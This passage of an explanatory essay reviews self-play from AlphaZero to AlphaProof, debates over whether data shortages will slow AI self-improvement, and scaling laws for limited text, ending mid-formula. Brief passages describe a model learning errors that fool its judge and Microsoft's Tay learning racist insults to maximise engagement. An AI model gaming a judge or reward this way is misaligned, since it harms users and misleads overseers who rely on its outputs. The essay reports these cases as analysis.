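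*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned each game separately, starting from random play. It did not use the rotated and reflected boards. It also dropped the 55% test, so the latest network always generated the training games. Its opponents, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, were superhuman world-champion programs that relied on rules and weights experts had refined over many years. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 games and lost none.

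*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, reports a longer match against Stockfish, with three hours per game and Stockfish running on as many processor cores as in its championship. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

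AlphaZero first outplayed Stockfish after four hours of training, but it learned less efficiently than that suggests, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating self-play games the whole time. The settings were almost identical for chess, shogi and Go, so the method did not depend on anything special about Go. The chess result also answers a possible objection to the Go result, that people were weak teachers. Stockfish was a far better player than any human, and AlphaZero surpassed it without studying its games.

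### From games to AI in general

Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2017 that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos was more cautious, telling Quanta Magazine that games are "a very, very unusual thing". His caution was justified for protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well, but it learned mainly from structures that biologists had measured rather than from self-play.

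Silver and Sutton make the general argument most fully in their 2025 essay, which divides the recent history of AI into periods. In what they call the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero discovered their own knowledge and exceeded human ability, but only on closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward. In the era of human data, language models learned a wide range of tasks from text but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect an "era of experience" that combines the two, with agents that act in the world over long periods and learn mostly from the results of their actions.

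Silver and Sutton argue that human data sets a limit not just through text but also through the ratings people give language models' answers during training. A rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a model trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which measure consequences. People can give these too. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted is giving a grounded reward, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and scores it is prejudging the cake. If professionals had scored AlphaGo Zero's moves by how good they looked, the program would probably have learned to play like a professional.

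Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to science. An agent trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have explained a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained it in religious terms. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. This largely agrees with Misra's view that a model trained on old physics would stay within it. Misra treats this as a limit on language models, but Silver and Sutton treat it as a reason to let models run experiments.

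They think suitable rewards are plentiful because so much in the world can be measured, including costs, exam results, heart rates, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a separate network would turn that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would then use the user's satisfaction to correct the reward when it went wrong, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of independent learning.

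Their best evidence from outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through trial and error with the proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics is far more open-ended than Go, so AlphaProof does extend the method. But a proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go, so AlphaProof is little evidence about rewards like heart rate, which are noisy and only loosely connected to what the user wants.

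Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulation to reality. They argue that agents can now do so because they can use computers as people do and because reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue a purer version of the idea. Its investor Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains agents by reinforcement learning with no pre-training or human data.

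### When judging is easier than producing

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, considers what self-play would need where no exact rules exist. The sceptic objects that AlphaGo had a clear win condition, while a new piece of reasoning has none. The believer replies that a model only needs to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it, and that language models already seem better at explaining what is wrong with an answer than at finding the right one.

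The arithmetic behind this reply is encouraging, because a model can improve even if its judge makes many mistakes and never gets better. Suppose a model answers 20% of problems correctly, and a judge, perhaps the same model, accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 16 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so half are right. If the model trains on these until half of its own answers are right, the next round of accepted answers will be 80% right. If it then trains to match that accuracy, the following round will be 94% right.

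This only works if the judge's mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the wrong answers. Suppose that 20 of the first 100 answers are right and 5 contain a particular error that the judge always accepts. Since the judge accepts only 80% of right answers, each round makes the error 1.25 times as common relative to right answers. After seven rounds, the model has learned to make the error more often than it answers correctly, because the error is more likely to persuade the judge.

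AlphaGo Zero relied on an imperfect estimate, v, of its chance of winning, and its search also worked because judging a later position was easier than finding the best move. But every self-play game ended with a result that the network could not change by misjudging the position, and training corrected v to match that result. A language model that grades its own essays has no such result to correct its grades. The case for self-play is therefore strongest where a verifier can at least sometimes check the model's judgments.

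Patel's sceptic also objects to the amount of computation self-play would need. AlphaGo needed an enormous amount to search a game with at most a few hundred possible moves per turn, and searching possible lines of human thought would need far more. In December 2023, Patel himself gave a 70% chance that bigger models, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to human-level general AI by 2040, but thought that language models were in serious trouble if neither self-play nor synthetic data worked. He knew of no public evidence then that either worked at scale, and he has since raised doubts about how far such training can go.

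### What the argument needs

Self-play relied on things that Go provided, which are easy to overlook because the game suited self-play so well. The argument applies to another task only to the extent that the task provides them too.

The task needs a verifier that measures the right thing. Domingos gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. In his account, Tay learned that racist insults were the best way to do so, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Go doesn't have this problem, because its rules determine who wins and winning is the whole goal.

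Self-play requires attempts that take little time and few resources. AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and very fast. A professional who played 1,000 games a year for 50 years would play 50,000. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn pointed out to Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated results came from settings like this, and that a simulated robot arm misses details of touch that matter for screwing on a bottle cap. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from physical experience can go no faster than the physical events themselves. A new drug would still need real trials, for example. They suggest this limit may naturally slow AI progress.

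The learner also needs a fair chance of succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 in 100, a batch of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of including a success that training can reinforce. At a rate of 1 in a million, the chance is 0.01%, and the learner gains nothing from nearly every batch. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because two players who move at random still produce a winner. Jang considers this the main reason AlphaGo's method is so elegant.

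Most tasks have no equivalent. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. This is why Patel's believer starts with a model that already gets long proofs or programs right 1 time in 100, and expects training to raise that to 10 and then 90 times in 100. Such a model gets its first right answers because it was trained on human text, just as AlphaProof began with human proofs. Outside two-player games, the argument is therefore usually that a model starts with human data and improves further through experience. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human data, which most of its successors do not need to do and which Ineffable Intelligence will find much harder to repeat.

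Finally, the task has to become harder as the learner improves. Patel adds in a note that a judge can also be too good. In one method of generating images, one network makes pictures and another is trained to detect the fakes. If the second gets far ahead, it rejects everything, and the first no longer learns which of its attempts were closer. Self-play avoids opponents that are too weak or too strong because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. A proof checker, by contrast, can verify a proof but doesn't propose theorems, so a program that has proved every theorem in its training set will learn nothing more until someone supplies harder ones or it can invent them itself.

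## The case that feedback from the world is the real limit

A proof checker can settle whether a proof is right, but most work has no equivalent. Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this will limit AI more than any shortage of text. He disputes the common expectation that once AI systems can do AI research, they will improve one another inside a data centre and soon surpass people at everything. He thinks such systems would get better at AI research and at passing tests, but would not learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company until somebody put them to work on such problems. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

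### Practice and the missing records

Reed starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they have practised, and he cites their uneven abilities as evidence. He describes a system that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is nowhere near able to practise law, and that consistently loses at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments (simulated tasks with a built-in verifier). Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed reasons that companies would not have to fix weaknesses one at a time if practice at one task carried over widely to others.

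Some improvement does carry over to domains that are hard to verify, though. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that it was hard to find a domain, even among these, where models had not improved a lot since GPT-4. Companies might also fix weaknesses one at a time because each fix is worth paying for.

To learn a job, a system needs either a record of people doing it or a chance to try it and see what happens. Reed argues that for most jobs developers have neither, and compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Suppose the commentary says that White's knight "dominates the centre" and that Black "faces a long defence". A model could learn to predict perfectly what commentators say about strong knights, but it would never choose a move during training, so it would get no feedback from winning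 or losing.

How well a model learns a game from text depends on the kind of text. Zhang and colleagues trained small chess models on written records of the moves in games, and the models learned to play at a rating of about 1,500. Reed's example of the other kind of text is strategy advice, which is plentiful online for the popular game Dominion. He says Claude can write compellingly about Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

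Reed also asks how far AI coding would have got if the internet had never existed. He guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for its absence. He thinks they are in that position now for most other tasks.

### Why Reed thinks simulation cannot fill the gap

A developer without records could have an AI system simulate the job and practise in the simulation. Reed objects that somebody must then decide whether each attempt succeeded, and a system that doesn't yet understand a job cannot write a good test for it. He reports that even in coding, the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. A system that practised running a simulated restaurant might learn to please the simulated diners but still go bankrupt running a real restaurant.

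Reed is more tentative about a further reason, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. People often reveal what they want only when they act. Until a company offers a new drink at $3, nobody knows how many people will pay that much for it, including the customers, and no simulator can work it out, however intelligent it is. Reed compares such a simulator to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans for weeks, and his plans are almost useless within about five minutes of play.

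This is a good argument that a system needs contact with real customers, but it does not establish how much. People who start companies lack the same information, and some learn enough from a few months of sales. Whether an AI system could do that depends on its sample efficiency.

### Driverless cars and slow feedback

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of self-driving cars, which had to learn from real-world feedback. In the article's account, the cars developed along a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades rather than hours, because safety and practical constraints slowed each round of learning. Unlike a chess program, which can lose a million games without hurting anyone, a car has to be reasonably safe before a company can send it into traffic to learn more.

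Part of the delay is statistical. If a fault causes a dangerous moment once in a million miles, a test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week will encounter it about once every ten weeks. Even if a repair does nothing, the fleet has a 5% chance of going 30 weeks without trouble, so engineers need about 30 trouble-free weeks to be fairly sure that a repair worked. A larger fleet would shorten the wait, but more computing power would not. As the cars improve, the remaining faults become rarer and each takes longer to study.

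Driverless taxis eventually reached the roads, which is evidence that progress was slow, not that it stopped. Driving is also an unusually hard case because a mistake can kill someone, whereas a system that designs advertisements can fail thousands of times with little harm.

Reed expects delays even where safety is less of a problem. He described to Transformer a hypothetical in which every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. He suspects developers would need months of such data just to begin, their first attempt to use it would fail, and they would need more time to learn how. These problems could add several years.

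### How much more data machines need

Current models need far more data than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the ratio is 50,000 for one trained on 10 trillion. He also notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting 16 years of experience with the physical world as training.

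Patel doesn't think evolution explains the difference. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, too little to store anything like the terabytes of parameters in a leading model.

Nor would larger models close the gap. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In the one Patel uses, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and which people call the Chinchilla law,

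loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computing power between N and D in the best way, the term with N is about 0.82 times as large as the term with D. An infinitely large model would have no N term. The D term could then be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss, which means the model could manage with about 8.5 times less data. Patel puts the saving at about ten times.

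Developers no longer divide computing power this way. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data as the law recommends for their size. For such a model, the same formula gives a more than 100-fold saving, larger than Patel's figure but still much smaller than the gap.

Reed doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency. Patel and Han's experiment gives him some support. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But the experiment measured savings in computing power, so it provides little evidence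 about how much data a model needs. Much of the improvement in the data came from better filtering of web pages. Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could work on filtering by running experiments, without more data from human experts.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, agrees that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, but he replies that nobody plans to use them for that. He expects AI systems first to match people at AI research and then to improve their own software very quickly inside a data centre, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. They would learn most other jobs only after that, with a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

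The reply depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games when trained from scratch on each. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. A physicist can't just start practising medicine, but could have learned medicine with the same brain. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory. Reed's evidence about uneven abilities concerns trained networks, so it does not refute the claim that one learning algorithm can work in many domains.

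Davidson's examples are all successes, though, and people tend to forget algorithms that worked in only one domain. AlphaZero also had exact rules and a perfect simulator for every game it learned. It would have neither in a sales department, so its success in three board games is weak evidence of how well it would do there.

Davidson adds that AI companies can look for algorithms that transfer to new tasks, something evolution never did. They could develop one on mathematics and coding, then test it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, government computer systems and a few real jobs. If it failed, they could revise it and try again.

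Davidson thinks developers could raise sample efficiency by improving training from scratch, generating synthetic data from a few real examples, or finding an entirely new approach. They could also improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material in its context without changing its parameters. He concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved so far.

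Greenblatt described on the Dwarkesh Podcast how in-context learning might develop. Developers would train a model in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out an unfamiliar situation quickly, with limited resources and real penalties for mistakes. Such a model would not start out knowing how to be an engineer at TSMC, but could learn on the job. He gave the example of a current model studying a large, unfamiliar codebase. After an hour, it may understand as much as a person does after a few weeks, but its understanding then levels off well short of that of a programmer who has worked on the code for two years.

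Patel, who was interviewing Greenblatt, replied that a very smart graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt thought that someone who learns new fields quickly would do a pretty good job after some time to train, practise and talk to people. They agreed that their disagreement was about how well skill at verifiable tasks transfers to tasks like this negotiation, and Patel called that an empirical question.

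### What 300 years of recordings would contain

Even an efficient learner needs something to learn from. Davidson uses the example of 1,000 workers with cameras to estimate how quickly people could provide it. If 1,000 people in the same job were recorded for four months, the recordings would cover 4,000 months of work, or about 333 years. Something that happens to a worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times.

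How useful the recordings would be depends heavily on the learner. At 1,800 working hours a year, 333 years is about 600,000 hours. If they contained 2,000 words an hour, the rate Patel assumes for ordinary life, they would provide 1.2 billion words. That is several times what a person hears while growing up but a tiny fraction of a language model's pre-training data. The recordings would probably be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person.

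The recordings would also contain many short stretches of experience but none longer than four months. If a manager made a decision whose effects appeared two years later, the recordings would show the decision but not whether it was right. They would be good data for imitation learning and for jobs where results come quickly, but they would lack much of the feedback that Reed thinks matters most. The scale is also daunting, since covering 1,000 different jobs would take a million people. Davidson says four months would be enough if the whole world worked together.

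Davidson is less sure that companies would share their data at all. An AI company could use one firm's records to build a system that it then sells to the firm's competitors. In principle, the AI company could pay more for the records than they are worth to the firm, but a note to Davidson's Forethought essay shows how the bargaining might fail. In his example, three companies in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the profits are $5, but the third company now controls something scarce and takes $4 of that. Each company therefore does better by holding out while the others sell, so the deal may collapse.

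Davidson still expects most firms in competitive industries to let AI train on their records, because a firm could keep the resulting AI for its own use, and its rivals would then struggle not to do the same. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in such industries within a year of the explosion. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel says that if models learn mainly from being used, AI companies may get the data by offering discounts to customers who let them train on their work and denying their best models to those who refuse.

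### Whether sample efficiency helps when the data is missing

As a matter of arithmetic, Reed is right that better sample efficiency doesn't help where there is no relevant data, because a learner with no examples learns nothing, however much it could get from each one.

But sample efficiency determines how much data someone has to go out and collect. Suppose a person can learn some task in 20 hours, and a machine needs 10,000 times as much practice. That is 200,000 hours, or over a century of working time. A machine as efficient as the person could finish in the first week. Both machines start with no data and have to get some from outside the data centre, as Reed says. He expects this stage to be laborious and expensive because he assumes it will take a lot of data.

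Learning efficiently helps less when feedback is slow. A fast learner might need to see three product launches rather than 3,000, but if each launch's results take a year to arrive and each launch depends on lessons from the last, it still needs three years.

Reed also questions how developers would find such an efficient algorithm. He argues that they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good algorithm from a bad one, and that an isolated data centre doesn't have such a set. Davidson replies that people can already perform and check a vast range of tasks on a computer, and that an algorithm that transfers between very different digital tasks will probably transfer to physical ones too. Nobody can settle this until a developer has such an algorithm and tries it on ordinary jobs. But the assumption that the data centre is isolated is fairly unrealistic, because AI companies already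 have customers and can hire experts.

### Whether the handicap is equal at every stage

Davidson expects some kinds of data to run short during the explosion. Developers have to construct one of these kinds, data better than the best human work. They could let a model think about a problem for a long time and then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly, but this uses a lot of computing power.

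New techniques also lack training data. Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such writing would exist. The system could write a paper about it, but a model with poor sample efficiency would learn little from one paper. AI systems doing research might therefore match people on old techniques but fall behind them on techniques the systems had just invented. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. Developers could respond by generating many varied examples of the new technique in use, or by building models that learn more from each example.

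He argues that progress still accelerates despite both shortages, because they slow every stage by roughly the same proportion. In the Forethought essay's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the shortages, these steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

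This follows if the handicap multiplies the length of every step by the same factor, but not if it adds a fixed delay, such as a three-month wait for results from outside the data centre. The table extends Davidson's example by assuming that, without the handicap, each step would take a quarter as long as the one before.

| Step | No handicap (months) | Each step 50% longer | Each step three months longer |
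|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 3.06 |
| Total for ten steps | 5.3 | 8.0 | 35.3 |

With a fixed delay, each step is still shorter than the last, but after the first few, the steps are nearly the same length. Ten steps take about three years instead of eight months.

Davidson expects an equal handicap at every step beyond human level because none of those steps can draw on better human examples. That seems right about the examples, but it doesn't show that replacements for them will stay equally hard to construct. They could become harder, as the remaining faults in a self-driving car do, if more advanced systems need problems that take longer to set and check. They could also become easier. Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear once models can learn a new technique from little data. He also considers a model in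 which data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the best human work and then stops getting harder, so progress above human level accelerates more than forecasters would have expected.

Fixed delays are less of a problem in AI research than in most jobs, because the research happens inside the company and many experiments are short. Greenblatt thinks the hardest part to verify is the judgement needed for very large experiments, where researchers get only a few attempts. Davidson's claim is therefore more convincing for the explosion in AI research than for what follows it, when systems have to learn jobs in which results take months or years. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), he still thought shortages would not stop it.

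### Whether data could delay automated AI research

The explosion cannot begin until AI can do AI research, and Davidson concedes that data shortages might significantly delay this. Code is abundant, but few records demonstrate research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly between tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the research process. Reed made a similar point in Transformer, adding skills such as coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities.

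A reader of the Forethought essay suggested that the explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI has roughly human sample efficiency, because taste has to keep up with a changing field. If so, the efficient algorithm that Davidson expects the explosion to produce would have to exist before the explosion starts. Davidson thinks AI could match human researchers without such an algorithm, because AI systems would be much faster and more numerous, and could compensate for weak judgement by constantly checking and testing. In practice, he expects people to keep doing the parts of the work for which data is scarce.

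Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and disputes only how it will arrive. He says his claim about the data AI companies have is partly a guess. He makes an exception for coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can learn by being its own customer. He also accepts that a company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras, though this would still take time and money.

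Patel has moved away from Reed's position. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term", and in June 2026 he was still arguing that models need enormous amounts of expert data for every skill. After the August debate he said Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that AI research could speed up greatly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

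AI's success in mathematics helped change Patel's mind. Models have solved famous open problems but haven't shown that they can found new fields, and he thinks the ability to solve problems is even more valuable in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which it can measure. He also cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

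This is a strong reply to the claim that AI research lacks feedback. It is weaker for jobs like running a company, where Patel, like Davidson, relies on what automated researchers will discover. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeats his view that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

Whether automated researchers could supply those abilities depends partly on whether they can invent new approaches. Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at this. Patel thinks that much of AI research consists of persistently combining known ideas, and he gives the transformer architecture as an example. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, and many researchers had already recognised the value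 of its central mechanism. But it is much easier to see which ideas to combine in hindsight, so the example is only modest evidence that an AI system could have invented the architecture.

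## How much human text is left and how far it can be stretched

Public text is easier to count than the records of work in Reed's argument, which hardly anyone has kept. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the data stock, the total usable human-written public text, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It also gave an 80% chance that developers would start using all of it between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, so it is now possible to check how close they have come.

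### How the estimate grew thirtyfold

In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that such text was about half web pages and half curated material, such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections. Web pages are much more plentiful, so this raised the estimate fivefold. Other researchers found that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

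These changes turn 10 trillion tokens into 100 to 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure. The estimate rose thirtyfold in two years because researchers learned that models could use more of the existing text, and it could change again for the same reason. The 300 trillion tokens also include an allowance for repetition. If that accounts for a factor of two to five, the stock contains 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens.

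The estimate leaves out images, video and model-written text. It also leaves out private messages, which Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to use at scale because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them.

The date when text runs out also depends on how developers divide computing power between model size and data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, a size Epoch AI expected runs to reach in 2028. But many developers "overtrain", meaning that they train a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run afterwards. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about ten times the recommended ratio. Epoch AI calculated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up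 the stock by 2027, and by a factor of 100, by 2025.

### How much developers use now

The training sets that developers have disclosed for 2026 models are far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, about one pass through a corpus of more than 32 trillion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion that were selected more carefully. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 10.5 trillion tokens for two Japanese models.

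*Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a Korean model, but token counts are only roughly comparable across models. Tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens, differ in how much text they put in each one. The same data would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers the model's developers compared.

These figures are no higher than those from 2025. Epoch AI's list of training sets, which ends in August 2025, gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4. The Chinese company Moonshot trained the model in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion. Epoch AI found that language datasets had been growing 3.7-fold per year, but disclosed datasets have since stayed roughly level. If the largest had kept growing at the earlier rate from Qwen3's 36 trillion in April 2025, it would have reached about 290 trillion by December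 2026, almost the entire stock.

None of these models has come close to using all the available human text. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 11% of Epoch AI's central estimate and a third of the lowest figure in its interval. They are between 22% and 55% of the 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens.

The leading American companies may use more, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the size of their training sets. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch probably inferred this figure, since it roughly equals the model's estimated training computation divided by the computation each token requires. That estimate may include computation that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

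Datasets may have stopped growing because developers can't find more text that is good enough, or because they get better results by using computing power for something else, so the levelling off doesn't prove a shortage. Developers can also overtrain without adding text. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for any one token. It trained on 32 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,500 for each parameter in use, which is over 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. DeepSeek reached this ratio mainly by using few parameters at a time, whereas Epoch AI's 2025 date assumed that developers would reach such ratios partly by collecting more text.

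### What Sutskever meant by "peak data"

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". He meant that pre-training as developers then practised it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. People sometimes misread this as a prediction that AI progress will stop, or as a claim that developers had already used all the text. Sutskever said the existing data would still take the field quite far, and he discussed possible successors to pre-training, including AI agents, synthetic data and more computation at the time a model answers, before going on to talk about superintelligence.

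Sutskever also called data the fossil fuel of AI. The supply is similarly limited, since people wrote the internet over decades and developers cannot quickly produce another. But unlike oil, which can be burned only once, the same text can be used for training again. How much that helps depends on how much a model can still learn from text.

### What the Chinchilla law says about the remaining text

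The Chinchilla law, which Patel used to compare models with people, gives a rough answer. For N parameters and D training tokens, the loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. It is above zero because writing is partly unpredictable. Someone who reads "She ordered a cup of" cannot be sure whether the next word is "tea" or "coffee". A/N^a is the additional loss from too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^b is the additional loss from too little training text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

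The DeepMind researchers published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For 15 trillion tokens, D^0.28 is about 4,890, so the data term is 410.7/4,890, or 0.084. For 300 trillion tokens, D^0.28 is about 11,310 and the term is 0.036. Twenty times as much text therefore reduces the loss by 0.048. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so this reduction raises that probability by about 5% on average.

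A larger model cannot remove the data term, because N does not appear in it. The table gives the total loss for several sizes.

| Parameters | Loss with 15 trillion tokens | Loss with 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.848 | 1.800 |
| 1 trillion | 1.808 | 1.760 |
| 10 trillion | 1.789 | 1.742 |
| No limit | 1.774 | 1.726 |

An infinitely large model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a higher loss than a model with one trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calculated that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model could still bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing power under ordinary scaling. After that, the gains would level off.

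In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found a problem with the published constants. They recovered the original measurements from a graph in the DeepMind paper, fitted the formula again, and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the data term is 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion, so the remaining text would reduce the loss by only 0.021, less than half as much as with the published constants. The data term still applies to a model of any size, but more of the loss comes from E, which neither text nor parameters can reduce.

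The new constants are more believable because they agree with what DeepMind did. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that the researchers had reached by other methods. For that much text, the best model size is only about 17 billion parameters under the published constants, but 76 billion under the new ones.

Both versions are long extrapolations. The original experiments used at most about 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 30 times that amount. The formula also assumes that every token is new, which will become less true as developers run short of new text.

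### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, were the first to fit a widely used formula for repeated text. They replaced D with an effective amount of data,

U · [1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first. Four passes through a trillion tokens are worth 3.7 trillion new ones, and 16 passes are worth 10.6 trillion. However often the model repeats the text, it can never be worth more than 16.4 trillion. This was one of the findings behind Epoch AI's higher estimate.

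The formula wrongly implies that another pass over the same text can never do harm. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to overfit. It memorises details of particular passages that don't help it predict other text, so its loss on new text rises even while its loss on the training text keeps falling. Muennighoff and colleagues noticed such runs but left most of them out when fitting the formula.

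Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm as a separate term. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/[U(1 + R)]^b + P · R · N/U

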